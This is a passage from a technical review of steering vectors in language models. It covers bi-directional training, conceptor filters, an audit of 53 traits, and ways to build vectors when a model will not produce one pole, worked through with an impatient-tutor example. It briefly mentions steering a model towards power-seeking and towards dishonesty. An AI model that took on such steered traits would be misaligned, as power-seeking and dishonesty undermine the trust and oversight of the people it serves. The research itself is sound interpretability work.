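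Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses full responses instead. Each question comes with a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. Let $m(v)$ measure how much adding $v$ favours the target response:

$$m(v)=\log\frac{\pi(r_T\mid v)}{\pi(r_T)}-\log\frac{\pi(r_O\mid v)}{\pi(r_O)},$$

where $\pi(r\mid v)$ is the probability of response $r$ with the vector added and $\pi(r)$ is its probability without steering. At each training step, the method picks $d=1$ or $d=-1$ at random and adjusts $v$ to reduce

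$$-\log\sigma\bigl(d\,\beta\,m(d\,v)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. When $d=1$, this rewards $v$ for making the target response more likely relative to the opposite. When $d=-1$, it rewards $-v$ for doing the reverse. In an example with a power-seeking vector, adding it made the model more eager for power, and subtracting it made the model avoid power.

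One vector still has to serve both ends. Suppose the best push towards the target is $a$ and the best push towards the opposite is $b$. The vector $v$ for which $v$ is closest to $a$ and $-v$ is closest to $b$, in total squared distance, is

$$v=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

This simplifies what the training does, but it shows the compromise. If $a$ leads from neutral to loving text, (1, 0, 1), and $b$ from neutral to hateful text, (0, 1, 1), then $v$ is (0.5, −0.5, 0). This is half the contrast between loving and hateful text, without the intensity needed to move from neutral text to either one.

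*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that the method is also likely to struggle with drastic changes of behaviour, because training compares the steered model with the original, which encourages the steered model to stay close to the original's probabilities. The paper also cites a report that the method works less well on models of the size that companies deploy.

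*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains steering in both directions without example responses. The method makes small changes to some of the model's weight matrices instead of adding a fixed vector, and a coefficient of +1 or −1 sets the direction of the changes. Training rewards opposite shifts in the activations along an honest–dishonest axis. Two further constraints keep the text coherent and make the model's preferences move in opposite directions too.

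The training data are 800 pairs of prompts, identical except that one contains the word "honest" and the other "dishonest". The prompts end before the model responds, so nobody has to say which response is better. Clark tested the result on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. The score rewards answers that change in the intended direction, deducts those that change in the wrong direction, and penalises changes on control questions about arithmetic or favourite colours. The results for Gemma-3-1B were:

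| Method | Score (maximum 100) | Honesty answers changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompts | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Prompts written by a stronger model scored 13.0. Activation addition changed no answers, so its strength may have been too low for a fair comparison.

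Almost half of the control answers changed (last column), which seriously weakens the claim that the method controls honesty. The same problem appears in OLMo-3-7B-Think, where going from −1 to +1 moved the log-odds of the labelled answer by 0.8 on honesty questions, but by 1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. The learned axis may partly be a general tendency to give one kind of answer, like the yes–no axis that Nguyen and colleagues found in persona datasets. Opposite effects from the two signs therefore don't show that the vector is specific to the trait.

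The results also vary between runs and models. With default settings, Gemma-3-4B scored 5.5 and Qwen3-4B scored 9.3. After a search for better settings, Gemma-3-12B scored 43.9, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 9.4. In separate runs on Gemma-3-1B, removing the coherence constraint lowered the score from 21.4 to 5.2, while removing the constraint on preferences lowered it to 17.5.

Training both signs doesn't remove the need for calibration either, because +1 can come out as honest or dishonest depending on the random seed. Clark uses a small validation set to find out which. Steering against the model's trained behaviour often damaged coherence sooner than steering with it. But across 500 runs, only 8% of questions showed an asymmetry in the same direction for every seed, so much of the imbalance may come from the training run rather than from a stable property of the model.

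### Strengthening both poles with a filter

Adding the same fixed vector to every activation cannot make positive reviews more positive and negative reviews more negative. Suppose a linear classifier scores an activation $h$ as $w\cdot h+k$, with higher scores for more positive text. Adding $\alpha v$ changes every score by the same amount, $\alpha\,w\cdot v$, so if it makes positive text look more positive, it also makes negative text look less negative.

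Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use conceptors for this purpose in their papers of May and November 2026. A conceptor is a soft filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and weakens the others. To build one, subtract a centre from each activation and compute the matrix $R$ of average squared variation. The filter is

$$C=R\,(R+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets how strict the filter is. A direction with variance $r$ keeps a share $r/(r+\lambda)$ of its length. With $\lambda=1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90%, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

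The researchers fit the filter to activations from both poles together. If the two poles have equal weight, average within-pole variation $R_w$ and a difference of means $\delta$, then

$$R=R_w+\tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

The second term ensures that the difference between the poles counts as variation to keep. The first term adds other variation among the examples, which may include differences in topic and wording as well as in the trait.

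In the May paper, the ten main directions of the pooled activations captured at least 95% of the squared length of the difference of means for sentiment in two Gemma models, while directions from either pole alone captured only about 10%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found in November that such an advantage from pooling can depend on the choice of centre. They tested 20 directions on held-out groups of examples. When each fit was centred on its own average, the pooled fit captured more than the positive pole alone in all 15 combinations of model and concept, and more than the negative pole alone in 14. When all fits shared one centre, those counts fell to 4 and 6.

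The opposing examples mattered mostly because they supplied a good centre. Subtracting a pole's own average removes the information about where that pole lies relative to the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, using the shared centre raised the positive pole's coverage for sentiment from 76.8% to 85.5%, slightly above the pooled fit's 84.6%.

The May paper also tested the filters on generated text. On 500 prompts, text from the two filtered Gemma models scored higher for sentiment than unsteered text 68% and 72% of the time, compared with 56% for a difference-of-means baseline in both models. For politics and depression, the filters' rates were between 53% and 60%. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the baseline subtracted the average of random sentences from the average of both poles (the pooled contrast), because the researchers wanted a baseline that did not favour one pole.

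The filters also produced degenerate text less often than the baseline, but only when the filtered activation was blended with the original. Degenerate text, meaning output more than twice the normal length, appeared in 13% of settings with blending, 30% with the baseline, and 58% when the average activation was added without subtracting anything. Replacing the activation entirely with its filtered version steered more strongly but produced degenerate text in 38% of settings.

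In November, the researchers compared fixed addition with a filter that amplifies each activation's distance from the centre $c$:

$$h'=h+t\,C\,(h-c).$$

Positive and negative text lie on opposite sides of the centre, so the same formula pushes them apart. They applied this to 30 conditions across five models and used a fixed classifier to measure the evidence for the correct pole:

| Method | Comparator | Change at positive pole | Change at opposite pole | Both poles stronger |
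|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | opposite | +0.294 | −0.294 | 0 of 30 |
| Fixed addition | absence | +0.055 | −0.055 | 0 of 30 |
| Filter, 20 directions | opposite | +0.030 | +0.032 | 30 of 30 |
| Filter, 20 directions | absence | +0.018 | −0.008 | 7 of 30 |

The zeros for addition follow from the algebra and would be the same for any model. The difference between the filters is a real finding, and the love and hate example suggests a reason for it. An absence filter for love is centred halfway between loving and neutral text, at (0.5, 0, 0.5), and its main direction is (1, 0, 1). Hateful text at (0, 1, 1) is level with the centre along that direction, so the filter leaves it unchanged. If the hateful text were more intense, the filter would push it towards love.

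In the same table, addition works better than the filter for steering towards a chosen pole. The opposite contrast moved the positive pole almost ten times as far as the filter did, at a comparable size of intervention. The filter also can't be aimed at a chosen pole, because it strengthens whichever one the activation already leans towards. In a multiple-choice test in the May paper, Gemma-2-2B-IT leaned left before steering, and a political filter raised the probability it gave to left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80.

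These changes were measured in a classifier's score, not in generated text. A simpler amplifier, which uses only the line between the two averages, also strengthened both poles on average in every condition by that measure, yet it did worst when Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the methods on generated text. A judge compared each steered response with the unsteered one, and the steered response won only if it more strongly expressed the pole that the input called for.

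| Method | Wins against unsteered text |
|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 75.1% |
| Prompting | 74.4% |
| Filter, one direction | 50.1% |
| Filter, all directions | 47.1% |
| Adding the pooled average | 14.4% |
| Adding the difference of means | 13.4% |
| Amplifying along the line between averages | 11.8% |

The filter with one direction did at least as well as the full one, so the extra directions did not improve the text. Adding the difference of means had similarly low win rates on positive reviews (16.3%) and negative ones (12.9%), which suggests it had little visible effect at the strength used. Prompting was much better overall, but the filters had higher win rates on expressions of wellbeing (59% and 61%, against 50% for prompting).

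Reversing a filter $C$ gives $I-C$, which weakens the directions that $C$ keeps. The trait fades rather than turning into its opposite, because those directions contain both poles. In the May paper, a filter that kept opinions about abortion and removed those about LGBTQ rights raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. How cleanly this works depends on how many directions two concepts share. By the November paper's estimates, completely removing the main political directions would leave 82% to 96% of the squared length of the sentiment or depression directions. Removing the sentiment directions would leave only 67% to 78% for depression, so a model steered away from sentiment would also lose some of its ability to express low mood.

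## When a model cannot produce one end

Suppose a teacher-training college wants a chatbot that plays an impatient tutor, so that trainees can practise stepping in. A researcher could build a steering vector for impatience by taking the difference of means between impatient and patient replies to the same pupils' questions. But a helpful chat model may keep explaining things kindly even when prompted to be impatient, which would leave the researcher with text for only one of the two means.

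### Four causes

The model may refuse to write the target pole. The standard filter discards refusals, so a model that always refuses leaves an empty set, and an average over no responses is undefined. Without the filter, the formula still returns a vector, which is worse because nothing signals the failure. If a share $\rho$ of the target responses are refusals with average activation $\mu_r$, and the rest average $\mu_+$, the vector against neutral text is

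$$(1-\rho)(\mu_+-\mu_0)+\rho\,(\mu_r-\mu_0).$$

Suppose half the responses are refusals, and refusals lie three times as far from neutral text as the trait does, in a direction at right angles to the trait direction. The refusals then account for 90% of the vector's squared length.

Refusals also differ from one another. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which aims to make models offer alternatives instead of flat refusals, uses one vector for refusal itself and another made by subtracting bare refusals from refusals with a short explanation or a constructive suggestion. Both sides of the second vector are refusals, so it mostly captures their style. If a model refused curtly under an "impatient" prompt and apologetically under a "patient" one, the researcher would get much the same vector and mistakenly label it patience.

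Another cause is that the model shows the trait by default and keeps showing it when prompted for the opposite. If the replies to the impatient prompts are still patient, the two averages are nearly the same, and their difference is mostly sampling noise. Filtering helps only if enough replies pass. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the random error in that end's average is about seven times what it would be with all 1,000, and the 20 may come from a few unusual questions. Scaling the vector to length one, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, can hide the problem, because a vector made of noise then has the same length as any other.

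A model can also produce a crude imitation of one end of the axis. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Language models acting as raters deducted points for every inconsistency with a character's profile. The average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains, so scores fell most when characters became selfish rather than when they became malicious. Models often replaced manipulation with open aggression. The pattern held whether the prompts used the first or the third person. The raters' judgments of villainy may also have been crude.

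The standard filter won't catch a caricature, because a judge asked about hostility will give a shouting villain a high score. The vector then runs from the comparator to the caricature. For example, a model playing an impatient tutor might insult the pupil, when real impatience often means finishing the pupil's sentence or skipping a step.

Some traits, such as patience, persistence and keeping promises, need more than one reply to appear. One good explanation doesn't show whether a tutor is patient or would snap at the third request. If the model answers as usual under both prompts, the difference in activations is close to zero. If it instead announces the trait, for example by writing that its patience is running out, the vector represents the announcement rather than the trait.

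### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often these problems arise. Their 53 traits cover four domains: clinicians' behaviour, general style and personality, teaching young children, and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. They scored each trait in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b without steering, then added its vector at strengths up to $\alpha=2.5$. They sorted the traits by the average unsteered score, $B$, and the average gain at the highest strength, $\Delta$, both on the judge's 100-point scale:

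| Label | Unsteered score | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | $B\ge 70$ | $\Delta\le 10$ |
| Steerable | $B<70$ | $\Delta\ge 10$, with a rising trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | $B<70$ | $\Delta\le 10$, or no usable contrast |

A trait that starts above 70 and gains more than 10 points fits none of these definitions. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, and the researchers counted it as steerable. The results by domain were:

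| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b omit one general trait because the model refused to write any examples of it. A vector for that trait, estimated in a related model, still had an effect in gpt-oss-20b.

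The table has 53 natural results across the two models and only 6 intractable ones, so habit is a much more common obstacle than resistance. The habits also follow what developers train for. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, and those 7 included all six natural ones. The model's own replies may be a poor source for the undesirable end of such a trait. The audit doesn't prove that this end is missing, though, because Zeng and colleagues did not systematically subtract their vectors to see whether the trait would fade.

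The nine agentic traits (resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical) were natural in both models. But the test questions describe a situation and ask how the model would proceed, so the scores reflect what the model writes about its conduct in a single reply. An agent that describes a resourceful plan may still give up when a tool fails. In Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling tasks, persona vectors changed questionnaire answers but not choices, which is a reason to distinguish what a model says it would do from what it does.

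The full procedure tests 30 combinations of layer and strength, which takes roughly ten hours or more per trait on one GPU. Zeng and colleagues propose a faster screen that scores unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions. It labels a trait natural if the average score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples of it, and steerable otherwise. The screen agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). All but one of its errors, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, only led to an unnecessary full test of a natural trait.

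This agreement is partly built in, because the unsteered score also helps define the labels. The screen is still worth running before writing a full set of prompts. Also scoring a few replies under each pole's prompts would show directly which pole is missing.

The audit's labels are rough for other reasons. gpt-oss-20b judged all the responses, including its own. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model, but the researchers checked this for only three traits. They also did not test random vectors of the same length, so a gain of ten points might come from adding any vector of that length rather than from the trait's direction. Averaging over layers can also hide a real effect. A trait that gains 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the others has an average gain of 8, so it is labelled "intractable". Steering can also change a trait labelled "natural",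 as when steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points.

### What filtering leaves out

If researchers drop every trait that fails a filter, they keep the traits a model acts out easily, and their conclusions about "trait vectors" apply only to those.

*The Assistant Axis* keeps a trait if at least ten prompt pairs give scores at least 50 points apart. This rule makes it harder to keep traits that a model shows by default. If an impatient prompt lowers a tutor's patience score from 95 to 50, the gap is 45 and the pair fails. A pair that scores 0 and 50 on another trait passes, although its gap is only 5 points larger.

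The rule removed almost nothing. The analysis has 240 components in two of the models and 239 in the third, which suggests that at most one of the 240 traits dropped out. Each trait has 2,400 responses, or apparently 1,200 pairs, so the required ten pairs are less than 1%. If a trait's gaps were normally distributed with a mean of only 10 points and a standard deviation of 20, about 27 pairs would still have a gap of at least 50. A trait can therefore pass even when its prompts barely work. Averaging only the passing pairs wouldn't fix this, because their large gaps would be partly due to chance.

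The same paper's filter for characters removed more. Each of the 275 characters could supply two vectors, one from replies in which the model fully took on the role and one from replies in which it still called itself an AI. The filter kept a vector only if there were at least ten replies of that kind. This left 463 of the 550 possible vectors for Qwen 3 32B, 448 for Gemma 2 27B and 377 for Llama 3.3 70B.

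The Assistant Axis subtracts the average over full role-play only. Models tended to keep their AI identity when playing roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a researcher, so these roles may be under-represented in that average. If a share $f$ of the characters is missing, the average over those kept differs from the average over the whole list by

$$\mu_{\text{kept}}-\mu_{\text{all}}=f\,(\mu_{\text{kept}}-\mu_{\text{missing}}).$$

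If a model cannot play a quarter of the characters, the comparator moves by a quarter of the distance between the missing characters and the remaining ones, probably towards ghosts and bards. The missing characters can also differ between models, so a fair comparison would use only characters that all the models can play.

Filtering can change what a trait means as well as which traits remain. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) starts with 750 pairs of responses for each persona and model, and keeps a pair only if both responses pass. This keeps the questions matched, but it discards a good response whenever the one at the other pole fails. When too few pairs remained for one persona, the researchers adapted its prompts and added new ones. This was a sensible fix, but it made the persona depend partly on which wordings the model would follow.

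*AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors from lists of associated words, shows how a filter can remove the clearest examples. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each contrast, and filtering left about 165. One check rejected near-synonyms because they revealed the target word. For behaviours, it also rejected legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for honesty, so the researchers switched it off.

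Publishing the share of responses that pass at each pole would expose most of these problems. A low share is a reason to read the responses that passed, but it doesn't show that the vector is weak. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from snapshots with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later snapshots.

### Substitutes for the missing text

People can write the text for the missing end. The researcher runs this text through the model and records the activations, so the vector reflects how the model processes text with the trait rather than how it generates it. The vector also includes any other differences between the human writing and the text for the other end.

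Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used conversations between students and 21 expert tutors on an online maths platform. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the tutors' replies to write like an average tutor. They then trained a vector to make each tutor's real replies more likely and the model's average replies less likely. In the middle 80% of each conversation, steering raised the similarity between the model's replies and the real ones from 0.385 to 0.426, and a judge preferred the steered replies 58.7% of the time. In the opening turns, which are mostly greetings, similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321. At full strength, the vector also lengthened the replies, because the training objective gives long replies more weight.

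This vector may not represent a persona. All 21 tutors share one direction and differ only in how strongly it applies to them, and the learned strengths vary by only about 10%. The vector may mostly represent what real tutors have in common and the fine-tuned model lacks, which would also raise the similarity scores. A better design takes both poles from people, so that human style cancels. To check the resulting vector, one can project ordinary human replies and equally ordinary model replies onto it. The human replies should not score higher for the trait.

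A stronger model can replace the human writers. In *VSPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites a smaller model's responses towards opposite ends of a property. Because the same model rewrites both sets, much of its style cancels out. Rewriting only the missing end would leave that style in the vector.

A neutral comparator needs no opposing text, but the resulting vector contrasts patience only with its absence. Subtracting it should therefore give a plain tutor, not necessarily an impatient one. Scoring patience and impatience separately would show whether the tutor became impatient or only less patient. If the comparator is the default model, a trait the model already shows, such as patience, almost cancels out. A quick check is to compare the vector's length with the distance between two random halves of the default responses. If they are similar, the vector contains no usable contrast.

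An average over other traits can also replace the missing pole. *AutoLexSteer* does this on a small scale, averaging each behaviour's vector over three comparator words. A list of teaching traits would be a bad choice for patience. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, gentle, respectful, dependable, peacekeeping and adaptable were also natural in both models, so the average tutor is probably patient too. Recomputing the vector with each trait left out in turn shows how much it depends on the list.

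A model that won't produce one end of a trait axis may still produce a milder version of it. For example, a "brisk" tutor could stand in for an impatient one. *The Assistant Axis* similarly uses partial role-play to get vectors for characters that a model won't fully adopt. The vector measures the first part of the change, and a larger $\alpha$ is meant to supply the rest. This works only if the rest of the change lies in the same direction, and a very brisk tutor may be efficient without ever becoming irritable. One can test this with two mild levels, by computing the cosine between the step from default to slightly brisk and the step from slightly brisk to brisk. A cosine near 1 supports going further in the same direction. The two steps should use different samples of the slightly brisk level, because an error shared by both steps would lower the cosine.

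Vectors can also come from a related model, such as the version before chat training. They then measure the trait as that model represents it. Both poles must come from the same model, since otherwise the vector includes every difference between the two models. The models also need a common origin, because separately trained ones generally use different directions for the same thing. *The Assistant Axis* gives some evidence that related models keep similar directions. When the researchers ran responses written by Gemma 2 27B's chat version through its base version, the three main directions of variation had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat version's own. But the related model may lack the pole as well. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' base model, humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Researchers can test the transfer on a harmless trait that both models can produce,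 comparing the two models' vectors and including random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues also included in their steering tests.

A steering vector can be optimised using text from only one end of the axis. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* describes a language-modelling objective that adjusts a vector to raise the probability of the target text under the steered model. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce steering vectors, also without negative examples.

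These methods still have a comparator, although nobody chose it. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $y$ at $v=0$, which is the change to the vector that would raise that probability fastest. The first training step follows the average of $g$ over the target text. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the average of $g$ over the model's own responses to the same prompts is zero, so

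$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[g(y)].$$

Training therefore contrasts the target text with the model's usual output, using gradients instead of activations. The vector picks up everything that distinguishes the two, including the style of the text's author. To check for this, one can train a second vector on trait-free text by the same author and see whether it has similar effects.

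In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, training on target text alone suppressed traits as well as a method that trains on pairs on Gemma-2 models, but did worse on the larger Gemma-3 models. The paired method isn't meant to produce an opposite either. To suppress a concept, it removes any positive component of the activation along the vector and leaves the rest unchanged.

### An impatient tutor

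Patience is one of the natural traits in Zeng and colleagues' audit, in both models. They define its low end as impatience, abruptness and pushing ahead too quickly, and one of their test questions comes from a pupil who can't tell whether 30 is bigger than 13. To compare the substitutes, suppose that activations have three coordinates, for impatience, rudeness and human chat style, with these invented positions:

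- The model's default tutor is at (−1, 0, 0), and a plain textbook explanation is at (0, 0, 0).
- Asked to be impatient, the model is mainly rude, at (0.2, 1, 0). Asked to be brisk, it reaches (−0.4, 0.1, 0).
- The average over the model's other teaching styles is (−0.9, 0.1, 0).
- A patient human tutor is at (−1, 0, 1) and an impatient one at (1, 0.4, 1).

| Contrast | Vector | Length | Cosine with pure impatience |
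|---|---|---|---|
| Model's impatient attempt minus default | (1.2, 1, 0) | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Impatient human minus default model | (2, 0.4, 1) | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Impatient human minus patient human | (2, 0.4, 0) | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| Plain explanation minus default | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brisk minus default | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average teaching style minus default | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.71 |

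The vector from the plain explanation looks perfect only because the example treats patience and impatience as opposite ends of one line. If they were separate directions, this vector would remove patience without adding any impatience. The brisk vector depends less on the same assumption, but it is more sensitive to noise because it is short. The contrast between two human tutors is the safest here because it contains real impatience, and its main flaw is that it also includes a little rudeness.

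Impatient human text may be hard to find, because expert tutors on a teaching platform probably don't lose patience often. Teachers could instead write both versions of each reply, with the same facts and at a similar length. The pupil should be asking about 30 and 13 for the third time, because impatience grows with repetition, and the earlier turns should be identical at both poles. The average should include only the tutor's last reply.

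The researcher could then build the brisk vector from the same conversations and compare it with the human one. The two have different weaknesses, so a high cosine similarity between them would be better evidence than either vector alone. On new questions, adding the human vector should make the tutor skip steps and hurry the pupil. A judge should score impatience, rudeness and correctness separately. If rudeness rises as fast as impatience, the vector has captured the caricature. If the tutor starts getting sums wrong, the steering is too strong or the vector contains something other than impatience.
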